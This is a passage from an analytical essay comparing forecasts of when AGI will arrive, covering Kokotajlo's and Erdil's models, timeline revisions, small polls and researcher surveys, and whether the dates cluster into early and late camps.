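In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a year, and that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every 4 months. Starting from one-hour tasks, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, this takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months. His previous settings were three years of work and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which give 69 months from the same starting point. Nobody knows what task length is the right requirement, or whether there is one.

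The full model adjusts this trend for factors that could slow it or speed it up. Growth in computing power, investment and hiring may slow, which would delay the automated coder. AI may also speed up the research that improves it, and the group expects each doubling to be easier than the last. The argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

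Writing code faster doesn't help much if a company runs the wrong experiments. The second stage is therefore about what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once AI also matches the best human researcher at this, it can do all of the research on AI software without people.

In the third stage, AI improves itself. How fast this goes depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. If each takes b times as long as the last, then

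time for n doublings = time for the first × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With b = 0.7, the value in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, ten doublings take a little over three years. With b = 1.2, they take 26 years. The new model's median b is 1.2 when better research taste alone drives progress, though b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. More computing power and better coding also speed up progress, so the full model reaches superintelligence sooner than a b of 1.2 suggests.

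Those figures come from settings chosen by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, says the biggest reason Kokotajlo expects a faster third stage is his higher estimate of how quickly research taste improves (3.0 on the model's scale, against Lifland's 2.1). For the automated coder, Lifland says their judgements outside the model differ mostly because Kokotajlo has an intuition that coding agents will reach that level sooner.

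In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave 2028 as the most likely year for expert-level AI, meaning AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the end of 2030 as his median. This forecast is less certain than the one for coding because the model converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else only very roughly.

In August 2026 the group added a second way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates: a speed-up of 2 times now, 20 times when human coders become dispensable, and 5 months for the speed-up minus one to double. (Subtracting one makes zero mean "no help".) The wait is then

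5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

or until about May 2028. The starting figure is contentious. Staff at Anthropic reported a speed-up of 4 times in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But even starting from 1.04, the wait is only about 44 months, which means spring 2030. What matters far more is whether the exponential growth continues, and three or four years of it are needed if METR's lowest figure is right.

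The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the settings for each method and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

### The late case: Erdil's twenty years

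In 2023, Kokotajlo asked why ordinary engineering would take another 30 years after 2030, and added, "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" Erdil replied that his median mostly expressed the odds at which he would bet, and that he saw a one-in-three chance of the wait exceeding 75 years. He gave a fuller answer in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), where he expects the full automation of remote work in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it within 10.

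Erdil asks which trend people are extrapolating when they say AGI is close. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so he uses revenue. Jobs that can be done remotely pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages in the United States, and he estimates perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil thinks growth will slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

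He assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Taking seven doublings, with the first lasting a year, the wait depends on this assumption as follows:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | about 10 years |
| 20% | about 15 years |
| 25% | about 20 years |
| 30% | about 26 years |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 127 years |

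In the table, a mild slowdown gives a date in the mid-2030s, which contradicts Erdil's claim that allowing for any slowdown leads to multi-decade timelines. To get a date of 2045, the growth rate has to fall by about a quarter each time revenue doubles. That wouldn't be unusual for a young industry, but predicting it for AI is a specific claim.

The $20 trillion threshold also depends on AI costing about as much as the workers it replaces. If it cost a tenth as much, more than three of the seven doublings would be unnecessary. Erdil gives a separate reason to doubt that AI labour will be so cheap. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at research tasks that take an agent many steps. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution equipped people to do well, a pattern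 known as Moravec's paradox. In early 2025 the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip's worth of computing power, roughly the world's average output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become much better.

Erdil expects AI to need about as much computing as the brains of the people it replaces. He puts a brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, as much as four million brains. If chips keep improving at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total in 20 years will be around 10²⁶, or ten times that of all human brains. The figure for the brain is a guess, but if the total grows steadily over those 20 years, a tenfold error would move the date by only about five years.

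In the 2023 debate, Erdil also expected that AI in the early 2030s would still lose track during long pieces of work, fail to debug complicated code and have poor instincts about which research to pursue. He was particularly struck that GPT-4 seemed unable to play tic-tac-toe when it could do so many harder things. Readers found that it could follow the rules but missed easy wins. Erdil and Cotra both doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar skills as people do. Erdil would have moved substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game had become decent at a first-person shooter within an hour.

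By 2025 Erdil was putting more weight on the data and computing power that progress requires. Improvements in AI software come from experiments, which use a lot of chips, and many important improvements work only at large scale. A million automated researchers in one data centre would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. They would also lack data from real workplaces, which involve many details that coding tests leave out. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He expects explosive growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and can help build more chips, power plants and factories.

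### What each says to the other

The two sides get similar dates when they extrapolate AI revenue. AI Futures calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about fourfold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. Erdil's extrapolation without a slowdown gives 2032 or 2033. AI Futures concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off, but thinks AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. Erdil agrees that it can in principle, but expects this to matter only after broad automation.

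Revenue since then has fit Kokotajlo's forecast better than Erdil's. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing tenfold a year into the $10 billion range. But this is only one company, and Erdil predicted a slowdown over two decades. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update also warned that trial projects and generous financing can raise revenue even when AI's abilities don't improve.

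Kokotajlo takes seriously the claim that AI lacks two abilities, learning continuously on the job and learning from few examples, but he doubts that automating AI research requires either. A company could train AI on an enormous variety of long research tasks and pool what all its agents learn. In 2023 Cotra compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon but wouldn't do well in an office. If the system speeds up research enough, it may itself discover how to give AI the missing abilities. Erdil answers that a researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting clean results, so an AI without those abilities will keep getting stuck. Neither side can settle this with current benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people with late dates don't have to expect slow progress on benchmarks.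 They may think benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI does real work, and Epoch AI cites Mechanize as an example.

They also handle delays differently. Erdil thinks that big projects usually take some multiple of the expected time, so a forecast of a few years should be made much longer. Kokotajlo replied that this applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody halves the slope of a graph of falling solar-power costs because projects run late. His reply is fair, but it covers only the part of his forecast that comes from measured trends, and no measured trend covers the jump from an AI that can do a year-long coding task to one that beats experts at everything.

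Kokotajlo's group has moved towards Erdil's view on whether AI research can accelerate by itself. The model behind *AI 2027* left out the computing power that experiments use. The December 2025 version includes it, and in the median case, better research taste alone no longer makes each doubling faster than the last.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from forecasting different milestones. Kokotajlo's milestone needs one AI system that matches top experts. Erdil's revenue and brain calculations are about when AI will do the world's remote work, which also requires enough chips to run it at that scale. Erdil could therefore be right about the chips without Kokotajlo being wrong about when the first such system arrives. Erdil's other arguments, about data and missing abilities, apply to both milestones.

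### Revisions, and a mistaken 2034

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects Kokotajlo's past medians from public posts and forecasts. The table adds his two later updates and Erdil's dates for remote work.

| When | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
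| November 2023 | 2027 | about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | 2027, then 2028 | about 2055 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | about 2045 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | |

The first two dates are reconstructed from Kokotajlo's chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the one for November 2020 is for a "point of no return", not AGI itself. With those reservations, he moved from the late camp to the early camp within a year, and no middle date is on record. Lifland's median fell more gradually, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in mid-2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by the end of that year.

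Both men's dates moved later during 2025, mainly for reasons other than disappointing AI. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, and its authors attribute more of this to better modelling than to new evidence. With Lifland's settings, about two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Allowing for the computing power that experiments need added another year. Kokotajlo's intuition still favoured an earlier date, but he mostly deferred to the model.

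In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast, and some gave the new date as 2034. His median for AGI was in fact December 2030. In his December notes, 2034 is the year the automated coder would arrive if METR's task lengths grew at a steady exponential pace and his other settings stayed the same. He thought faster growth more likely. The newspapers may have taken the date from elsewhere, because the group says that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others mistook the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. Some also compared the old *most likely* year, 2027, with a new *median*, which made the change look larger than it was. His median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

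By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each also moved his forecast for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes partly because of the faster doubling time. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who were standing by their early predictions, but not more, because many other researchers disagreed.

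The August update shortened the dates slightly again. A reader who consulted the group's interactive charts reported that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027, down from 25% in April. His most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, even though his median had moved earlier. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could do all AI research was December 2028, a month *after* the more general milestone that should follow it. The dates are close enough for this to be harmless, but it suggests that his medians aren't precise to the month.

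The August forecast is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because the AI Futures Project now assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its forecasters had previously been unclear about this, though some already assumed it. Kokotajlo's date of November 2028 for expert-level AI therefore assumes this pace, and someone who expects governments to intervene should give a later date.

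### Closer in years

Erdil has moved further than Kokotajlo since 2023. In early 2025 he cut his wait from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue and AI's mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected. He didn't go further because progress at staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently had been about as fast as he had predicted. By April his wait was 20 years, for a milestone that if anything is harder than the 99% of remote jobs in the original question. (A date of 2055 to 2060 also circulates, from the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, but that is Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5% a year.)

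The gap between the two men's medians was about 36 years in November 2023 and 17 in April 2025. If Erdil still held to 2045 in August 2026, it was about 16. The forecasts converged less when measured as a ratio. The time until Erdil's median date was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023, about six times in April 2025 and, if Erdil still held to 2045, about eight times in August 2026. When neither forecast changes, the ratio rises as the earlier date approaches. Lifland made this point when a reader worried that his and Kokotajlo's forecasts were growing apart, noting that forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions.

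Cotra later moved her middle date earlier. In early 2025 she wrote that AI had improved at programming tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and that her forecast was now close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had placed himself halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, using the geometric mean. For waits of 13 and 4 years, this is about seven years, or a date near 2032. She would have moved even further if AI had been more useful to people who don't program. She had expected an AI agent to be booking her flights and restaurants by then, but none could do it well enough for her to use.

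## Small polls, and the people who answer "never"

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra can each name a year for AGI, though their years differ by decades. Some people can't name one, and a few say AGI will never come. The large forecasts give little information about these people. LEAP's 2050 headline, for example, leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. Some smaller polls allow "never" as an answer, or report individual dates in enough detail to show where people cluster.

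### A scale that ends in "never"

In late 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, posted *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*. One poll asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. Another asked about the "singularity", which the author loosely defined as a point after which nobody can predict events, or when economic growth becomes explosive. Voters were supposed to give their median year.

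They did this by choosing one of 21 positions on a line: each year from 2026 to 2030, then 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100, 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300, "later" and "never". Because the steps are uneven, a chart of the votes can show peaks that come only from the scale, but the medians are still informative.

The median for AGI was 2035. The author estimates that it would have been about 2034 if voters could have picked any year. The median for the singularity was 2038.5, midway between two options on the scale, 2037 and 2040, so the two middle voters must have chosen those years. In 2023, LessWrong users answering similar questions gave 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity.

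About 15% of voters expected AGI by 2030. At least half chose 2035 or sooner, and the only answers between 2030 and 2036 were 2032 and 2035, so at least a third of voters picked one of those two. The largest known group is therefore at the border between the early camp and the middle dates. The early camp's share could be anything from 15% to just under half, depending on how many of that group chose 2032.

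The author didn't publish the number of votes, or how many people chose "never". A companion poll on slowing down AI drew 39 votes. The author suspects that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, and that they expect AGI sooner than the rest of the movement does.

One respondent argued that nobody could give a median. The scale covered 275 years, so this person used a website to pick a random number from 1 to 275 and got 133, which means the year 2158. A second try gave 58, or 2083. The respondent had no idea which was the better forecast, and asked whether anyone had ever accurately predicted when scientists would solve a basic research problem. The argument draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that we can't predict the content of future knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it. If nobody knows the correct theory of intelligence, we can't tell how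 hard it will be to build a machine that fits it.

This is a reasonable objection to reading much into anyone's exact year, but a weaker argument against having a median, because a median can reflect ignorance. Someone who considered every year from 2026 to 2300 equally likely would have a median around 2163, and would be making a fairly strong claim that AGI is unlikely this century.

### Fifty-nine people who work on AI risk

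The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field of extinction risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Before the 2026 summit, in February, the organisers asked attendees when the chance that AGI had been developed would reach 50% and, as an optional question, when it would reach 25%. They defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopt it. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers.

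| | Year of 50% chance (59 people) | Year of 25% chance (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2033 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031 to 2036 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Earliest and latest answer | 2027 and 2045 | 2026 and 2040 |

The middle half of the 59 people's median years spans only five years. This range shows how far apart people's medians are, unlike the range that LEAP publishes. About 13 people gave 2030 or sooner and about 43 gave 2035 or sooner, so about 30 named a year from 2031 to 2035. No answer was later than 2045.

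At least half of these people gave 2033 or later, and most of those answers were middle dates, which would be surprising if forecasters avoided such dates. But the definition of AGI includes manual work, and several respondents said this had made their answers later. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. The same change for everyone would move the median to between 2030 and 2032, inside the early camp, so which camp these people belong to depends partly on whether AGI must be able to do manual work.

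The narrow spread also reflects who attends. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to build a career around its dangers, and so is unlikely to be invited. One critic complained that the organisers chose people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and guessed that these ideas represent about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The organisers accept that the group is self-selected. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, who were not chosen for their views on risk, gave dates spread over many more decades.

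### Those who say it is already here

An October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews found a wider range of opinion among 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The shares below come from Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and the numbers of people are calculated from those shares.

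| When will AGI arrive? | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| It cannot be achieved | 3.9% | 4 |
| All other answers | 30.1% | 31 |

Two-thirds of the respondents therefore think that AGI is here or will arrive by about October 2031. Playtech doesn't break down the other 31 answers, so we can't tell whether this survey has a late camp. The question about superintelligence included the answers "six to ten years" and "more than 25 years", so the AGI question probably did too. If most of the 31 chose more than 25 years, there are two groups with few people between them, but if most chose six to ten, the answers tail off after an early peak. Some of the 31 may have said that they didn't know.

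The 23 people who say AGI already exists fit awkwardly into the early camp because they are judging current AI against a definition, not making a prediction. "A wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than LEAP's "every" desk occupation, and someone could easily think that today's models meet the first but fall far short of the second. Vasco Grilo, who declined to answer a related survey because its terms were too vague, wrote in an August 2026 comment on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* that AGI might already have arrived or might never arrive, depending on the definition. Without the 23, the share expecting AGI within five years falls from 66% to 56%.

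Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, the true share who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%, and the true share who think it can't be achieved from about 1% to 10%. The sample probably isn't random, and a larger one chosen the same way would have the same bias. The four respondents who said AGI can't be achieved are enough to show that some published researchers hold this view, but too few to show whether it is becoming more or less common, even though their 3.9% is close to the 4.1% who answered "never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey more than a decade earlier.

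### "Not by scaling" is a different answer

Sceptics more often cite a much larger number. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher who doubts that scaling will be enough.

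The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. They chose which topics to answer questions about, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions were similarly popular, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people with an interest in the subject.

More importantly, the question was about a method and had no date in it. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040, which most people would call unlikely. If scaling fails, she thinks that some new method has a 40% chance of succeeding by the same year. Her overall chance of AGI by 2040 is

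20% + 80% × 40% = 52%

She would be among the 76%, and her median would be about 2040.

The Cybernews survey shows that real researchers combine these beliefs. Of the 103 respondents, 54 said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and 68 said it exists or will within five years, so at least 19 must have said both. A few of these answers may be confused, since anyone who thinks AGI already exists ought to think that current methods were sufficient, but only 20 people said they were, while 23 said AGI exists. The others who said both presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need one.

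It's also unclear what counts as scaling. In 2019, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* took "current methods" to mean techniques people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and admitted that this wasn't precise. Companies keep changing how they train models as well as making them bigger. An AAAI respondent could be right that the methods of early 2025 would never reach AGI, and AGI could still arrive in 2030 through newer ones.

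AAAI's other results suggest that many respondents had a specific missing technique in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. The report's chapter on robotics even says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots that match or exceed human performance. Tech Brew (2025) describes another survey of AI researchers, in which 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question didn't mention dates either, and someone who disagrees with "inevitably" may still think AGI is likely.

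### Why some people expect a very long wait

The Effective Altruism Forum respondent who wouldn't give a median made the fullest case for a long wait. This person thinks AGI is inevitable if science keeps progressing indefinitely as it has for the last few centuries, unless some unforeseen obstacle makes AGI unattainable. But they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000.

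The respondent's main argument is that nobody understands intelligence. The respondent is sure that human-like intelligence is more than a neural network a thousand times larger than today's. If such a network were enough, AGI would be close. The respondent thinks the right theory will be much more complicated and might depend on the fine structure of the whole brain, which neuroscientists don't yet have the tools to map. LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins are each confident that they know a route to AGI, but their four routes are completely different, which suggests that researchers are not converging on an answer.

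That is good evidence that most of the four are wrong. But only one of them has to be right, and companies can pursue several routes at once. The argument also assumes that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, but developers of language models have made most of their progress by training systems whose workings they don't understand.

The respondent's two claims are also in tension. If nobody can predict scientific discoveries, it is hard to see how anyone can be more than 99.99% sure that the necessary ones won't come in the next ten years. Laplace's rule, which uses only the long record of failure, gives about an 11% chance for the same period. The respondent can fairly reply that the rule ignores everything known about AI, and that several discoveries are less likely to all arrive in that time than one is. Those points might justify an estimate of 1% or even less,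 but an estimate of 0.01% requires near certainty that the most heavily funded approach in the field's history will fail.

A second argument is about energy. The respondent cites an estimate that a computer would need between 300 and 300 billion times the electricity consumption of the United States to match one human brain. That range spans a factor of a billion, so it isn't much of a guide. By Erdil's estimate, Nvidia's data-centre chips could already do the work of four million brains in 2024. The two estimates must use completely different ideas of what a brain computes. A real brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics don't require such enormous power, though today's chips might.

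Other sceptics make a more modest version of the energy argument. They cite Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning, one stage of language-model training, by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If the calculation is correct, it is a serious obstacle to this form of scaling. Ord's median forecast for very powerful AI is 2038, so he evidently doesn't think it rules out other routes.

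Researchers in what AAAI calls embodied AI argue that intelligence comes from a body interacting with a real environment. They say that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and that a system can't learn to act just by watching videos. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot could become AGI, but it doesn't support the answer "never". These researchers want to build robots, and their chapter is the one that reports no intrinsic obstacles.

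AGI could also fail to arrive because people decide against it. In the companion poll on slowing down AI, 13% of the 39 voters wanted nobody ever to build AGI. One voter in the timelines poll expected a warning shot and then a political backlash that might delay progress by ten years. Teun van der Weij pointed out in a forum post that 77% of AAAI's respondents prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Someone who expects a lasting ban could answer "never" while agreeing with Kokotajlo about how quickly the technology could advance, though wanting caution isn't the same as predicting a ban.

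## Do the answers form two groups?

People who answer "never" are at one extreme of AGI forecasting, and Kokotajlo is close to the other. Whether they belong to two separate camps depends on how many people are in between. The table gives the latest median from each person or group that has published one since the end of 2024. (It leaves out Metaculus' easier question, because "weakly general" AI falls well short of AGI.)

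| Median year | Forecaster | When | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| November 2030 | About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | Passes four tests, one of them with a robot | Metaculus |
| 2031 or sooner | 103 authors of AI papers | October 2026 | Does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Playtech |
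| 2032 | Dwarkesh Patel | 2025 | Learns on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work | Forethought |
| 2033 | 59 people who work on AI risk | Early 2026 | Does over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2033 or 2034 | Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo's | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| 2034 | Scott Alexander | Undated | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten |
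| 2035 | Effective Altruism Forum voters | Late 2025 | Does the intellectual tasks that expert humans do | *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* |
| 2038 | Toby Ord | 2026 | Could take over the world if its goals were bad, and doubles the pace of science and technology | Forethought |
| 2042 | AI researchers asked about tasks | December 2024 | Does every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Portfolio |
| 2045 | Ege Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Forethought |
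| 2047 if before 2100, about 2054 over all outcomes | LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 over all outcomes | LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Same as above | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2098 | AI researchers asked about occupations | December 2024 | Could do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL) | Portfolio |

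Lifland's date is the 2035 he gave at the end of 2025, less the year and a half he cut from his forecast in April. The 103 authors chose an arrival date rather than a year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, so their row is only roughly comparable with the others.

Of these 14 medians, four are in the early camp, six are middle dates and four are in the late camp. If the forecasts formed two camps, there should be a gap between 2032 and 2045, but neighbouring dates in that period are never more than four years apart. Including the chance that AGI never arrives creates a gap between Erdil's date of 2045 and the LEAP groups' 2054, but that gap is within the late camp.

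This list is a crude chart, since one row represents 1,900 people and another represents one. The AI Impacts date of 2042 comes from an average of many curves, so it could fall between researchers who expect AGI around 2030 and others who expect it around 2070, with few expecting it near 2042. Somebody must have given the 2033 median for the 59 people who work on AI risk, because it is the 30th of 59 answers. Alexander, Ord and Lifland also gave their dates as individuals, so at least some people hold middle dates.

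### How far apart two groups must be

Two groups of forecasters don't always produce two peaks. Take two equally large groups, each with medians that form a bell curve. Give both curves the same standard deviation, a measure of spread (about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre). Together they have two peaks only if

distance between the centres > 2 × standard deviation

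This is because a bell curve is domed within one standard deviation of its centre and flares outwards beyond that, like the foot of a hill. The combined curve can dip at the halfway point only if both bells are flaring there, so that point must be more than one standard deviation from each centre.

If the early group centred on 2030 and the late group on 2050, each would need a standard deviation of less than 10 years for the combined answers to show two peaks. Even then, the dip between the peaks might be hard to see. Its lowest point is only about 13% below the peaks when the centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, and about 36% below when they are 3 standard deviations apart. Groups of unequal size have to be further apart to produce a dip.

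The AI Impacts survey from 2023 shows how demanding this rule is. Among people who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In Adamczewski's tables, the middle 70% of answers run from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 for FAOL. Because both sets have long right tails, it makes sense to compare them by ratio, using logarithms:

ln(70 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.25

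On the same scale, each group's standard deviation is about 1, so the centres are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. If each group's answers are roughly bell-shaped on this scale, an equal mixture of the two would form one broad hump, even though the medians differ by half a century.

A distribution with a single peak can still put many researchers in both an early and a late camp. A bell curve on the ratio scale fits the three HLMI figures (7, 20 and 50 years) quite well. Cutting that curve at 2032 and 2045 would put about a fifth of researchers in the early camp, a third at middle dates and nearly half in the late camp.

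### A test that nobody seems to have run

Statisticians use the dip test to look for a second peak. They plot a line showing the share of people who named each year or an earlier one. If the answers have one peak, the line gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, whereas a second peak makes it steepen again. The test finds the closest line that answers with only one peak could produce, and measures the largest vertical distance between that line and the real one. This distance is called the dip. A computer then draws thousands of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, the borderline case between one peak and two. If fewer than 5% of those samples have a dip at least as large as the one in the real answers, chance is a poor explanation for the second peak.

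The test needs individual answers. AI Impacts has published the full anonymised responses to its 2023 survey, and Adamczewski's open-source code includes the same data. The most useful answers come from the roughly 850 researchers who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI. Answers from the researchers who gave probabilities are less useful because their median years come from fitted curves. The 59 answers from people who work on AI risk could also be tested, but a test on so few answers could easily miss a modest dip. LEAP's headline quartiles and Metaculus' combined curve don't show how individual medians are spread.

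Nobody appears to have published a formal test for two peaks, such as a dip test, on people's AGI dates. The closest work is Adamczewski's charts of the probabilities people gave for fixed years, which he judged by eye. For full automation of labor (FAOL), most answers are very low for 2060 and near certain for 2500, and for years in between they cluster near 0 and 1. A single wide spread of dates would also produce this pattern.

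### How surveys can create clusters

The three latest dates in the table all come from questions about every occupation, or every mainly non-physical one. Most of the early and middle thresholds allow exceptions, with phrases such as "virtually all" or "90%". Some of the distance between the two ends therefore comes from the questions. (It can't all come from them, since Patel's threshold covers any white-collar work and his date is 2032.)

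Forecasts can differ even when the questions are meant to be equivalent. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace meant "task" to be general enough to include a whole occupation, but the HLMI and FAOL dates still came out decades apart. Adamczewski adds that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable" because the answers depend so heavily on the wording. If so, two clusters of dates could come from people with the same vague opinion who were asked different questions.

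Forecasters also favor round numbers. Adamczewski lists 18 percentiles for people who named years for HLMI and FAOL, and 16 are multiples of five. An answer of "10 years" or "20 years" in 2023 means 2033 or 2043, while someone asked for a calendar year may well say 2030 or 2040. Hundreds of identical answers can make a dip test indicate separate peaks, so analysts should spread each answer over a few years before running the test.

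The uneven spacing of the options in the Effective Altruism Forum poll could create a late peak even if opinion were evenly spread. If voters chose the nearest option, 2037 (between 2035 and 2040) would cover two and a half years of predictions, while 2050 (between 2045 and 2060) would cover seven and a half. With predictions spread evenly across the years, 2050 would therefore get three times as many votes as 2037. Open-ended options distort the results more because they cover an unlimited range of dates. In the October 2026 survey reported by Playtech, 12.7% of respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, an option that covers every date after 2051.

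Forecasts also depend on when they are made. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which forecasters put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. They warn that the finding rests on limited data, but four consecutive rows in the table fit it. AI researchers said 2042 at the end of 2024 (about 18 years away), Erdil said 2045 in April 2025 (about 20), and the two LEAP groups said 2047 and 2050 in spring 2026 (about 21 and 24). The late camp's agreement may partly reflect a habit of placing very uncertain technologies about twenty years ahead.

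That explanation can't be complete, because Portfolio reports that the researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey. A forecaster can also change camps without the table showing it. Metaculus is in the early camp in July 2026, but 80,000 Hours recorded the Metaculus median as 2033 in February, which would have made it another middle date.

### Do companies and academics form the two camps?

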